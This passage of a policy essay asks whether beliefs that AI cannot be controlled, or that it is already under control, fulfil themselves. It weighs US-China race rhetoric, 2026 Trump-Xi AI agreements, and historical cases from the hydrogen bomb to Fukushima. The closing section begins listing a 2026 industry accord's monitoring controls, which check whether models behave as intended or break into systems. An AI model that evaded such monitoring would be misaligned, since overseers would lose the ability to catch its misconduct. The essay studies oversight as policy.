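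China's ambitions in chips and AI predate the export controls of October 2022. Beijing set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and announced its goal of leading the world in AI in 2017. The controls probably made self-sufficiency more urgent and persuaded Chinese companies to buy domestic chips that they would once have rejected.

The Action Plan declared a race in July 2025. Fifteen months later, Rendall and his co-authors still saw no Chinese race to superintelligence, which suggests that American words alone do not have a large and rapid effect on Chinese behaviour. Triolo thought that officials in Beijing knew of the American belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage, but that they had probably not worked out what it implied for them.

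The plan's opening line could have done less visible harm by weakening Chinese advocates of safeguards. An official who proposes slow, careful licensing has a harder time when colleagues can point to an American plan to dominate the field. Testimony from such advocates that this happened would be valuable because they attend meetings that outsiders don't. But it would not establish what Beijing would otherwise have decided, and people who lose an argument are often quick to blame events abroad. According to Chen, China has continued to add regulations as its AI industry has grown, although this too comes from state media.

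After December 2025, American officials kept talking about a race while the government let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, which allows a rough comparison between the effects of race talk and those of export controls. Chinese companies ordered few of the chips, which suggests that China's drive for self-sufficiency will outlast the controls that hastened it. Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and agreed to communicate better about the risks of AI, so race talk evidently did not stop Beijing from negotiating. But both governments also wanted to preserve a truce in their trade war, so their willingness to talk may have had little to do with AI.

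Words and controls are also not fully separate causes. Sullivan's argument about national security helped to produce rules that cut off Chinese companies' supply of chips. A comparison that attributes the effects of those rules to the controls alone will therefore understate the influence of the words that led to them.

The American claim that whoever wins AI wins everything could also do more damage later, if Chinese leaders came to believe it. If they then saw American companies approaching AGI, they would have a reason to act before it was too late. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics that warned of Chinese action against Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, or of attempts to disrupt American AI projects. Washington sees a large American lead as safety, but to China it could look "like a closing window". Beijing's decision would then depend on how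 seriously it took the American claim, even if the claim were wrong.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and received Xi in Washington in September. Shortly before the Washington meeting, American and Chinese teams held talks on AI, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. At the summit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

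CBS News reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Progress afterwards seems to have been slow. On November 11, Bessent still hoped to set up a channel for the United States and China to notify each other of risks, and to compare standards for testing large models, according to *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a report from the Chinese broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网).

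Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the new chip restrictions. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The Chinese state news agency's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, ed., 2026), is vaguer. It says Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it mentions no agreement on military decisions.

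Bessent's version would extend a November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries have therefore found some common ground on AI under two very different American presidents. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at a summit in Miami in mid-December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

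These agreements show that America and China can cooperate on some AI issues. But they were fairly easy to make because, as reported, they don't require either country to train a weaker model, give up chips or let inspectors into its data centres. Bessent said that keeping humans in charge of military operations had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview called for American companies to keep their lead. An agreement that limits how powerful AI may become would be harder. The reported talks did not get as far as negotiating one, so they provide little evidence about whether it would succeed.

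Rendall and colleagues think joint work on safety might succeed even if attempts to limit AI fail. No country gains when a rival loses control of its superintelligence. For a similar reason, the United States told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to fire a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The comparison is imperfect because these devices do not make a weapon more powerful, while a technique that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful. Each government would have to decide which discoveries it could share without helping its rival to compete.

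## Four past cases in which control was called futile

Nobody can yet check the prediction that AI is ungovernable, but people made similar predictions about the hydrogen bomb, the spread of nuclear weapons, the supersonic airliner and the internet, and we know what happened in those cases. For each, we can ask what people predicted, what policy the prediction shaped, what happened, and whether the belief helped cause the result. The last question is the hardest, because we have to guess what would have happened if people had believed something else.

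### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–50

In September 1949 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Some American scientists and officials wanted to respond by building a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb, or "Super". A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb, which splits heavy atoms, to fuse light ones, and its designers can make the explosion almost as large as they like by adding fuel. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the other commissioners in October that an intensive effort was "the way to stay ahead".

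The commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer. On October 30 the General Advisory Committee (1949) reported that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. None of the eight members present endorsed such an effort. They objected to the Super because its use would mean killing civilians on an enormous scale. They did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, and in the same report they urged more work on atomic bombs for the battlefield.

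They disagreed about whether American restraint should depend on the Soviet Union. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wanted to renounce the bomb unconditionally. They thought it "by no means certain" that the Russians would build one within a decade, and believed that America's atomic bombs could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb if they did. The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted to invite all nations to pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect another country's preparations for a test, even without inspectors.

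The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied with a race claim. McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, quoted their reasoning in a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books. It would be "intolerable", they wrote, for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not, and unilateral American restraint "will not prevent the development of such a weapon elsewhere". In these passages the chiefs compare a Soviet monopoly with a world in which both countries have the weapon. They do not rank a world in which neither has it, so the passages cannot show whether the two countries were in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

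On January 31, 1950, President Truman met for seven minutes with the three officials he had asked for advice on building a hydrogen bomb. According to an aide, he asked whether the Russians could do it, and everyone nodded. "In that case," Truman said, "we have no choice." In his public statement, he promised that the work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy (*Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman Library, 1950).

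Truman also faced pressure at home. The Atomic Energy Commission had warned him that a congressional committee was preparing to take up the matter and that several scientists had become "missionaries for the project", according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the committee, hinted that Congress might react badly if the president did not go ahead. The belief that the Russians would build the bomb may therefore have mattered less to the decision than Truman's question suggests.

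### Was there a chance to stop it?

The Russians could indeed build thermonuclear weapons. The United States tested its first large thermonuclear device on November 1, 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller one, with a yield of about 400 kilotons, in August 1953 and a more advanced design in November 1955.

Soviet work had also begun well before Truman's decision. *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (1996), by the weapons scientist German Goncharov, reconstructs the history from Soviet documents. In March 1948 the spy Klaus Fuchs handed over a detailed description of an American design. Soviet leaders took it as a sign that the Americans might be making great progress, and that June they ordered their own scientists to investigate a hydrogen bomb. Truman's belief therefore does not meet Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy, which requires the belief to be false at the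 start.

But the American decision may have sped up the Soviet programme. In June 1949, Soviet scientists recommended how to organise further work, but Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the project, took no new administrative decisions on their recommendations until the day of Truman's announcement. Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates* recounts that a Soviet committee discussed the hydrogen bomb within four days of the announcement. By the end of February, the government had ordered a one-megaton weapon, with a target date of 1954. The timing suggests that the Soviets were reacting to the American decision, though Beria may have wanted to finish the atomic bomb first, which his scientists tested in August 1949.

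American tests helped the Soviet scientists in another way. They had been struggling to design a very powerful bomb when the United States set off a huge explosion in March 1954. From this they concluded that an effective method must exist, ruled out the designs they had already tried, and worked out the right principle within about two months. If the United States had not tested its bomb, Soviet scientists would have had to discover for themselves that such a bomb was possible.

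Bundy thought the two governments might have missed a great opportunity to ban tests of thermonuclear weapons, an idea that built on Fermi and Rabi's proposal. Nobody could be confident in a design without testing it, and the United States had just detected a Soviet atomic test from outside Soviet territory. A ban would therefore have needed no inspectors, whom Stalin would never have accepted. Both sides could have continued theoretical research, so neither would have fallen far behind if the other cheated. The two governments did agree in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere, without inspections.

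Negotiators would have had to decide how much fusion the proposal should allow, because the General Advisory Committee strongly favoured "boosted" atomic bombs, which use a little fusion to split heavy atoms more efficiently. Stalin would also have had to accept an American lead in atomic bombs with no prospect of overtaking it with a bigger weapon.

Andrei Sakharov, who joined the Soviet project in 1948 and later won the Nobel Peace Prize as a dissident, thought American restraint would have achieved nothing. In memoirs quoted in EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov*, he wrote that Stalin and Beria already understood the weapon's potential and would have seen restraint as a trick or stupidity. The American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* also states that Soviet leaders needed no persuading to build it.

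Sakharov worked on the programme, but in 1950 he was a 28-year-old physicist with no part in deciding policy. His account is most damaging to the majority's plan, which relied on the Soviet Union following an American example. Bundy acknowledged that neither Oppenheimer nor his ally James Conant ever gave solid reasons for expecting this. Fermi and Rabi's offer depended less on trust. If the Americans had tested a bomb, the Soviet Union would have been free to do the same, provided it could detect the test. A month after the American test of 1952, Beria wrote to his scientists that "certain data" pointed to a test.

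A Soviet refusal still seems more likely than not. But American officials couldn't have known this in 1950, and they had little to lose by asking, since their first large test was almost three years away. Nobody put the idea to Truman. Bundy found no record that anyone had asked Fermi or Rabi to elaborate on it. He blamed secrecy, which kept the best scientific advisers from arguing in public, and the mistrust that followed the Soviet blockade of Berlin.

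Bundy also found a futility claim about Washington. That autumn Oppenheimer warned the diplomat George Kennan that any arms-control plan less strict than the existing American proposal would provoke too much dissent for the government to approve it in time. Oppenheimer may have been right. Bundy thought it possible, but could not prove, that Oppenheimer kept quiet about a test ban for this reason. If he did, his pessimism helped to prevent anyone from finding out whether he was right.

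Waiting would also have been less dangerous than Truman's advisers feared. Strauss later argued that the United States had started just in time, but the physicist Herbert York compared the two countries' tests and concluded that the Americans could have done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear test and still caught up in time, protected meanwhile by a much larger stock of atomic bombs. Bundy accepted this as a technical argument but doubted that any president could have survived the political damage. He thought Truman had chosen correctly between the options he was given, and that the mistake was to consider only two.

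### How the choice closed

The best time to ban the hydrogen bomb was before anyone had one. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* quotes the report that Truman approved, which had raised the question of whether finding out if the bomb would work might prejudge later decisions. In early 1952 the science administrator Vannevar Bush privately urged Secretary of State Dean Acheson to seek an agreement before the first test. By then the project had so much technical and political momentum that Acheson would not try to change it, and Bundy thought Acheson was almost certainly right that nobody could. The claim that the bomb was inevitable had been doubtful in 1949 but was roughly true two years later, partly because officials had acted on it.

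In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), the political scientist Matthew Rendall examines why nuclear weapons in general have been so hard to give up. In his summary of the argument, *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, he applies the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people disagree about how dangerous it is. By the time they agree, institutions have grown up around it and it is hard to remove. After 1945 many scientists and some politicians called for international control of atomic energy, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it.

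Rendall's second explanation concerns incentives. Many people think that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer but would make the next one far worse. The people alive today get most of the benefit, while later generations bear much of the risk. Each generation can therefore reasonably keep the weapons out of self-interest, although the danger adds up over time. Rendall thinks that AI might follow a similar course if each step towards more powerful systems brings large rewards and only a small chance of disaster.

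This reason for pessimism doesn't depend on anyone's false belief. But Rendall also cites survey research from the 1980s on why people who feared nuclear war seldom named it among their country's biggest problems. They thought of it as a distant danger they could do nothing about. That sense of futility may have made it easier for politicians to leave the weapons in place, though it did not create them.

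### The spread of nuclear weapons

By 1963 four countries had tested nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. At a press conference that March, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing 15, 20 or 25 of them. He added "unless we are successful" because he was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests.

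After China tested a nuclear bomb in October 1964, some American officials began to wonder whether trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons was worth the effort. They thought that if India or Japan wanted a bomb to deter China, the United States might do better to accept it, or even help, than to quarrel with a friendly country and fail. Secretary of State Dean Rusk was among those who doubted that the United States should oppose every new nuclear state.

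President Johnson asked a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defence, to examine the question. Its members included Herbert York. They considered accepting some proliferation, but in January 1965 they unanimously advised against it. They warned that the world was "fast approaching a point of no return" and recommended a treaty and much stronger pressure on other governments, including allies.

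The administration did not adopt the whole programme at once, partly because it conflicted with a plan to share control of nuclear weapons with West Germany and other allies. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect on March 5, 1970 (Willis 2013, *Nuclear Proliferation Through Critical Security Studies*). Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise not to acquire such weapons. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate about disarmament.

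By 1975 there were at most seven nuclear states, counting Israel, which has never confirmed that it has the bomb, and India, which had tested what it called a peaceful device. Today there are nine, with the addition of Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa also built six bombs but dismantled them.

Kennedy's forecast may have proved wrong because it prompted governments to act, or it may have been too high from the start. The political scientist Moeed Yusuf reviewed decades of such forecasts in *Predicting Proliferation* (2009) and found that nuclear weapons had consistently spread more slowly than most experts expected, partly because forecasters paid too much attention to which countries could build a bomb and too little to which ones wanted to. Sweden, for example, had the technical skill and spent years studying the option, but many Swedes, including members of the governing party, opposed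 it.

The historian Francis Gavin has supplied evidence for both explanations. In *Same As It Ever Was* (2010), he argued that Americans had repeatedly exaggerated the danger of proliferation. Elsewhere he has credited the Gilpatric Committee with helping to change American policy. He has also described how hard Washington then worked to keep other countries from getting the bomb, using security guarantees as well as threats. South Korea and Taiwan had weapons programmes in the 1970s and curbed them under American pressure.

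Those two cases are the best evidence that the warning was partly self-defeating, because both governments wanted a bomb and stopped after somebody intervened. They don't explain the whole gap between nine states and 25, since many of the others would probably have gone without a bomb anyway because of cost, domestic politics or an alliance with a nuclear power. Fear of having many nuclear states was also only one motive for American policy. Washington wanted to keep its influence over its allies, and Moscow particularly wanted to keep the bomb out of West German hands. Their shared interest in stopping the spread made the treaty easier to reach than a limit on their own weapons.

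If Johnson had decided that proliferation was inevitable and helped friendly countries to arm, their rivals would have had more reason to arm too. The forecast could then have come true, and the people who made it could have said they were right all along.

### The American supersonic airliner

In 1962 Britain and France agreed to build Concorde, an airliner that would fly at about twice the speed of sound. The Soviet Union was developing a similar aircraft, the Tupolev Tu-144. Najeeb Halaby, the head of the US Federal Aviation Administration, warned President Kennedy that without one of its own the United States would lose tens of thousands of jobs and billions of dollars to foreign manufacturers. In June 1963, when Pan American reserved six Concordes, Kennedy committed the government to an American supersonic transport, or SST. Taxpayers would cover 75 percent of the development cost. Boeing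 later won the contract with a design larger and faster than Concorde.

Supporters kept using the argument as costs grew. President Nixon said in September 1969 that somebody was going to build supersonic airliners, and the only question was whether passengers would fly in American or foreign ones. This was a race claim about money and prestige. It persuaded two presidents from different parties, and the programme lasted eight years.

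Opponents argued that the SST would make too much noise, might damage the atmosphere and would not earn back its cost. They mostly did not dispute that Concorde would fly. One of them was the physicist Richard Garwin, who had drawn up the design for the first American hydrogen bomb test and had since led a White House review of the SST. In March 1971 the House voted narrowly to end funding, and the Senate agreed, 51 to 46. An attempt to revive the project failed in May.

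The rivals continued, as supporters had said they would, but gained little from it. The Tu-144 carried passengers only in 1977 and 1978. Concorde entered service in 1976 and flew until 2003, but its makers built just 20, counting prototypes, and only British Airways and Air France bought any. Pan American and TWA, the two largest American customers, had dropped their options in 1973.

The American industry did suffer at first. Boeing laid off thousands of SST workers when it was already cutting many jobs because airlines were ordering fewer aircraft. Its 747, which had entered service in 1970, was slower than an SST but much cheaper to run per passenger, and it dominated long-distance travel for decades. Airbus, the European company that eventually caught up with Boeing, did so with ordinary subsonic airliners.

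So "if we stop, they won't" was true, but the conclusion that America would therefore lose was wrong. The claim also did not help Congress judge whether winning was worthwhile. Rising fuel prices after 1973 made supersonic flight even less attractive. Nobody voting in 1971 could have known this would happen, so opponents were somewhat lucky to be vindicated so completely.

The American withdrawal may also have contributed to Concorde's failure. In 1973 the United States banned civilian supersonic flight over its territory because of the noise. The ban took away the profitable routes across the country, and a government with its own supersonic airliner to sell might have been more tolerant. Concorde's failure therefore does not reliably show what would have happened if the Americans had not withdrawn.

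Belief in a race had its clearest effect earlier, when it led the United States to start a programme that airlines thought commercially doubtful. Concorde's backers also worried about American competition. In 1964 a new British government wanted to cancel the aircraft, but its treaty with France had no provision for leaving, and it feared that the French would sue. The treaty kept Britain in a project it no longer wanted, so treaties can make a technology harder to stop as well as easier.

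### The internet

In the 1990s many people thought governments could not regulate the internet. Information could cross borders instantly, users could hide their identity, and a website illegal in one country could move to another. John Perry Barlow, a songwriter and activist, told governments in a 1996 declaration, "You have no sovereignty where we gather." The engineer John Gilmore had already said that the network treats censorship as damage and routes around it.

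President Clinton applied the idea to China in March 2000, in a speech urging Congress to approve permanent normal trade relations. He said China had been trying to crack down on the internet. He wished it good luck and, to laughter from the audience, compared the effort to "trying to nail Jell-O to the wall". Members of Congress who worried about repression could use the claim to tell themselves that trade and technology would loosen the Communist Party's control.

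American domestic policy was permissive. A 1996 law protected websites from most liability for what their users posted. In 1997 the Clinton administration announced that the private sector should lead in electronic commerce and that governments should avoid undue restrictions. This policy was based partly on the belief that regulation would not work, but also on the constitutional protection of speech and the hope of economic growth. Some rules failed for reasons unrelated to enforcement. In 1997, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on indecent material online because it violated the First Amendment.

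A French court soon tested the claim. In 2000, campaigners asked it to stop Yahoo from offering Nazi memorabilia to users in France, where it was illegal to display them for sale. Yahoo answered that it could not tell where its users were. Three court-appointed experts estimated that Yahoo could identify about 70 percent of French users from their internet addresses, and close to 90 percent if it also asked them to state their nationality. The court ordered Yahoo to comply, and in 2001 Yahoo removed the items from its auction site altogether, though it said the ruling was not the reason.

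Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu open *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006) with this case and use it to explain what the prediction had missed. A government can put pressure on intermediaries that have offices and assets within its borders, such as internet providers, search engines and banks, without having to catch every user or shut down every foreign website. Imperfect control can also work, because most people will not go to much trouble to evade it. New York's attorney general used the same method in 2002, when he persuaded Citibank to block credit card payments to online casinos.

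China did this on a much larger scale. Rules issued in 1996 required all international traffic to pass through gateways that the government controlled, where it could block foreign sites. The authorities also made Chinese internet companies responsible for what their users published, which gave the companies a reason to censor it. China blocked Facebook and Twitter in 2009, and Google moved its search service out of mainland China the following year. Chinese companies built popular replacements, so most users could shop, chat and watch videos without much noticing the absence of the blocked sites.

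People can still get around the filters, but access alone changes less than Clinton's generation expected. Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) gave university students in Beijing free tools for reaching blocked sites and found that the tools alone did not lead them to seek out politically sensitive news. Students who also received temporary encouragement to read foreign news kept reading it afterwards. Censorship therefore depends partly on keeping people from learning what they might want to read.

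The belief that control was futile had different effects in the two countries. In the United States it was one of several reasons for having few rules, which then made the internet look naturally lawless. In China it did not sway the government, which had begun building controls four years before Clinton spoke. American predictions that the internet would set China free may even have encouraged Beijing to spend more on controls, which would make the predictions partly self-defeating. But China's leaders had ample reason to fear uncensored news anyway.

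### Comparing the four

| Case | What people predicted | Policy it shaped | What happened | Did belief cause the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb | The Soviet Union would build it whatever America did | Truman ordered work to continue | Both countries built it | It probably sped up the race and closed off a small chance of a ban |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 15 to 25 nuclear states, unless governments acted | A treaty and pressure on would-be nuclear states | Nine nuclear states today | Partly self-defeating, but also too high from the start |
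| Supersonic airliner | Rivals would go ahead and America would lose | Subsidies from 1963 until Congress ended them | Rivals went ahead and lost money | It started the American programme, but could not make the aircraft profitable |
| Internet | States could not control it | Few rules in America | China controlled it | It contributed to light regulation in America, but had little hold on China |

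The predictions about rivals were right for both the hydrogen bomb and the supersonic airliner, but stopping was a good decision only for the airliner. A country without Concorde lost nothing important, while a country without the hydrogen bomb might have faced an enemy that had it. Evidence that China will keep developing AI therefore settles only part of the race claim. The rest depends on how much harm falling behind would do, which may differ between a chatbot and a system that could disable another country's defences.

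Forecasts of nuclear proliferation and of a borderless internet made a similar mistake by assuming that people would do whatever they could. Many countries able to build a bomb did not want one, and many Chinese users able to evade the filters did not try. Analysts could repeat the mistake with AI if they assume that every country able to train a dangerous model will do so. But the fact that many hold back is less reassuring where one determined builder would be enough to cause a disaster.

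Pessimism seems to have done the most damage when a few people made the decision in secret. Truman's advisers never studied the Fermi–Rabi proposal. By contrast, the Gilpatric Committee examined the argument for giving up and rejected it, and Congress heard years of public argument about the SST. This may be a coincidence, since the hydrogen bomb case also had the highest stakes and the least trust, and openness might not have changed the outcome.

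The cases also differ from AI in how easily outsiders could observe the technology. Thermonuclear explosions scatter debris that other countries can collect, and an airliner has to fly where people can see it. A rival's AI is harder to measure, so a ban modelled on Bundy's would be harder to check. But governments can put pressure on chip makers, power companies and data centres, much as China did on its internet providers.

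These four cases were chosen to show different outcomes. Two of the four predictions about control look wrong in hindsight, but the share of all such predictions that are wrong could be different. Estimating that share would require a list of technologies, including obscure ones, chosen without regard to how they turned out. It would also require a rule for scoring mixed results such as the biological weapons treaty, which most countries joined and the Soviet Union secretly broke.

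## How confidence in control can lead to neglect

Safeguards need people to pay for them, test them and act on the results. People who believe a danger is already handled may stop doing so, and the danger then returns. The claim that AI can be governed can therefore become false because people believe it.

Neglect tends to develop in steps. Someone with authority declares the danger managed, and money and skilled staff move to problems that seem more urgent. People then treat further warning signs as false alarms. Eventually a safeguard decays, or nobody builds a new one despite the warnings.

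Ignoring a warning can be reasonable. Suppose an alarm goes off in 90 percent of real failures and in 5 percent of cases where nothing is wrong. A manager who thought beforehand that there was a 10 percent chance of failure should raise that to 67 percent on hearing the alarm. A manager who started at 0.1 percent should raise it only to about 2 percent, and might well ignore the alarm. That is sensible if the 0.1 percent figure came from years of testing, but it can lead to disaster if the figure came from a press release.

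To show that confidence caused neglect, we need evidence that people skipped a precaution because they thought the danger was under control. After an accident, almost any missing precaution looks like complacency, but people may have lacked money or information, or had something to gain from doing nothing.

### Do treaties lull governments?

Arms control experts argued about this for decades. When the US Senate considered the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the Joint Chiefs of Staff feared it would create euphoria in the West and weaken the will to pay for defence. Critics of later treaties called this effect "lulling". They thought democracies were especially prone to it, because voters who saw their leaders sign a treaty might stop supporting military budgets, while Soviet leaders did not depend on voters. On this view, a treaty could weaken the West even if both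 sides kept it.

The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones examined the idea in "Lulling and Stimulating Effects of Arms Control", a chapter of *Superpower Arms Control*, edited by Carnesale and Haass (1987). Lynn-Jones also considered the opposite effect, that an agreement can stimulate new military effort. A reviewer in Foreign Affairs wrote that, on the book's evidence, agreements had not lulled the United States into spending less on defence, "quite the contrary".

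An agreement can stimulate spending in several ways. Generals may demand new weapons in return for their support, negotiators may want programmes to bargain with, and both sides can move money into whatever the treaty leaves out. The Joint Chiefs backed the 1963 treaty on condition that the United States kept testing underground, maintained its weapons laboratories, stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests and got better at detecting Soviet tests. About two-thirds of all American nuclear tests took place after the treaty. In 1972 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, tied his support for the SALT I agreements on missiles and missile defences to money for a new submarine and a new bomber. President Carter approved the MX missile in June 1979, days before he signed SALT II.

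American defence spending fell in the early 1970s, but the United States was also leaving Vietnam. *The Limits of Control* (1983) argued that arms talks had mainly assured Soviet superiority in key weapons. Such superiority would be evidence that the talks lulled the United States into neglecting its defences only if Washington would have built more weapons without them.

The 1963 treaty may have lulled the people who wanted stricter limits on nuclear weapons, but not the military, which had a budget to defend. Once tests moved underground, people worried less about fallout, and the American campaign against nuclear weapons lost much of its support, although both countries went on testing and building. The historian Paul Boyer counted the treaty among the causes of this decline, along with the Vietnam War, which drew activists away. The precedent is worrying for AI because the companies that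 build it are rich and well organised, while support for limiting it depends heavily on public concern.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 at first looks like a much clearer case of lulling. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. A British draft had provided for on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union left verification out of the text they negotiated. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

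At the time of signing, the Soviet Union was beginning a massive expansion of its own programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that besides five military facilities, nearly 50 institutes and production plants worked on the weapons under civilian cover. Many belonged to Biopreparat, which presented itself as a pharmaceutical organisation. Western governments did not grasp the scale of the programme until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain.

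Trust in the treaty explains little of that delay, at least inside governments. In 1975, the year the treaty took effect, an American newspaper reported that satellites had photographed suspected germ-weapons plants. In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and within a year the United States was publicly asking whether Moscow had broken the treaty. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The National Interest's *Anthrax Killed Dozens in Russia in 1979* points out that the treaty had no formal means of monitoring compliance, so the United States had no right to inspect.

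Some outsiders believed the Soviet explanation. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had urged President Nixon to give up biological weapons, found it plausible in the 1980s, though he later led the research in Russia that traced the deaths to a leak from a military plant. But sceptics also had a reason, unrelated to faith in treaties, to distrust American accusations. In 1981 the United States had accused the Soviet Union of supplying a toxin weapon called "yellow rain" to its allies in Southeast Asia. Meselson and others found that the supposed weapon was largely bee droppings, which made the true accusation about the leak easier to dismiss.

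Poor intelligence was probably the main obstacle. From above, a plant that grows germs for weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines, and the West had no well-placed source before Pasechnik. American officials had also concluded by 1969 that biological weapons had little military value, so they had less reason to search hard for a Soviet programme or insist on inspections. This was a kind of neglect, but it came from thinking the danger was small rather than from believing the treaty had dealt with it. The Soviet Union had also long resisted on-site inspections, so insisting on them might have meant having no treaty.

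Even after Pasechnik's defection, the British and American governments raised the matter mostly in private, partly to protect their relations with Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1990 Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, brought the Soviet foreign ministry a written denial to send to the two governments. A deputy minister told Alibek that he knew none of the denial was true.

The treaty did not reassure the Soviet side either. Alibek recalled in his memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues did not believe the Americans had stopped. Without inspections, that suspicion could serve as a reason, or at least an excuse, for cheating. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put secrets at risk. A claim of futility, rather than complacency, thus helped leave the treaty without inspectors, and it still has none. United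 Nations inspectors did help force Iraq to admit in 1995 that it had made biological weapons, but Iraq had lost a war and had to accept inspections that few countries would agree to.

### The safety myth at Fukushima

The evidence that reassurance did harm is stronger in Japan's case. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). A tsunami about 14 metres high then flooded most of the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down. TEPCO had prepared the plant for a tsunami of about six metres.

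A government-appointed panel reported in July 2012 that TEPCO and officials had failed to see the danger because they were "bound by a myth of nuclear safety" (quoted in Rappler's *Japan, TEPCO ignored nuclear accident risks*). Earlier that month, a separate commission appointed by parliament, NAIIC, had concluded that the causes were all foreseeable.

Japan missed some fairly specific precautions. In 2008 TEPCO's own engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site. Managers doubted the forecast behind the calculation and asked for more study instead of building defences. Official guidance told plant designers that they need not plan for a long power loss, on the assumption that power would soon return. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American regulators ordered plants to prepare for losing large parts of a site. Japan's regulator learned of these measures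 but did not tell plant operators about them. NAIIC thought the measures might have prevented the accident, according to Mother Jones' *Fukushima a "Manmade" Nuclear Betrayal* (2012).

The myth hindered such precautions because each would have cast doubt on the utilities' assurances to local residents and courts that their reactors were safe. TEPCO admitted in October 2012 that it had feared new measures against severe accidents would alarm residents, help people suing to close plants, and create pressure to shut reactors down until the work was finished. An independent inquiry found that in 2010 Niigata Prefecture wanted to rehearse for a nuclear accident caused by an earthquake, but the regulator warned that this would cause unnecessary anxiety, so the prefecture rehearsed for heavy snow instead.

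It is less clear how many managers believed the myth themselves. The government's panel thought it had blinded them. NAIIC was harsher, and Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012) quotes its finding that regulators and TEPCO's management "deliberately postponed" decisions. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that NAIIC also found a "cozy relationship" between regulators and operators, who put their own organisations ahead of public safety. People who deliberately postpone a precaution presumably know they may need it. A public reassurance can therefore block safeguards even when the people giving it privately doubt it, as long as they expect to suffer for contradicting it.

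*Lessons From Fukushima* compares four investigations and finds that their sponsors deeply distrusted one another. The investigations still mostly agreed that preparation had been poor and oversight weak, although TEPCO's own report differed on some points. Their agreement despite this distrust makes the findings more credible. But people investigating a disaster look for the attitudes that preceded it, and the same attitudes may have done no harm elsewhere.

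Other Japanese plants fared better in the same tsunami. Onagawa was closer to the earthquake, but its builders had put it on higher ground. At Tokai, the operator had raised a protective wall after the local prefecture published a new tsunami estimate, and the higher wall kept enough cooling pumps running. Both plants had the same national regulator as Fukushima, so the myth discouraged precautions without making them impossible.

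### The White House Accord

In American AI policy, the reassurance most likely to have a similar effect is that companies can police themselves. Speaker Johnson had already said this when President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". He also called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal duties, as Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

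The Accord asks each company for four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into computer systems
- an internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
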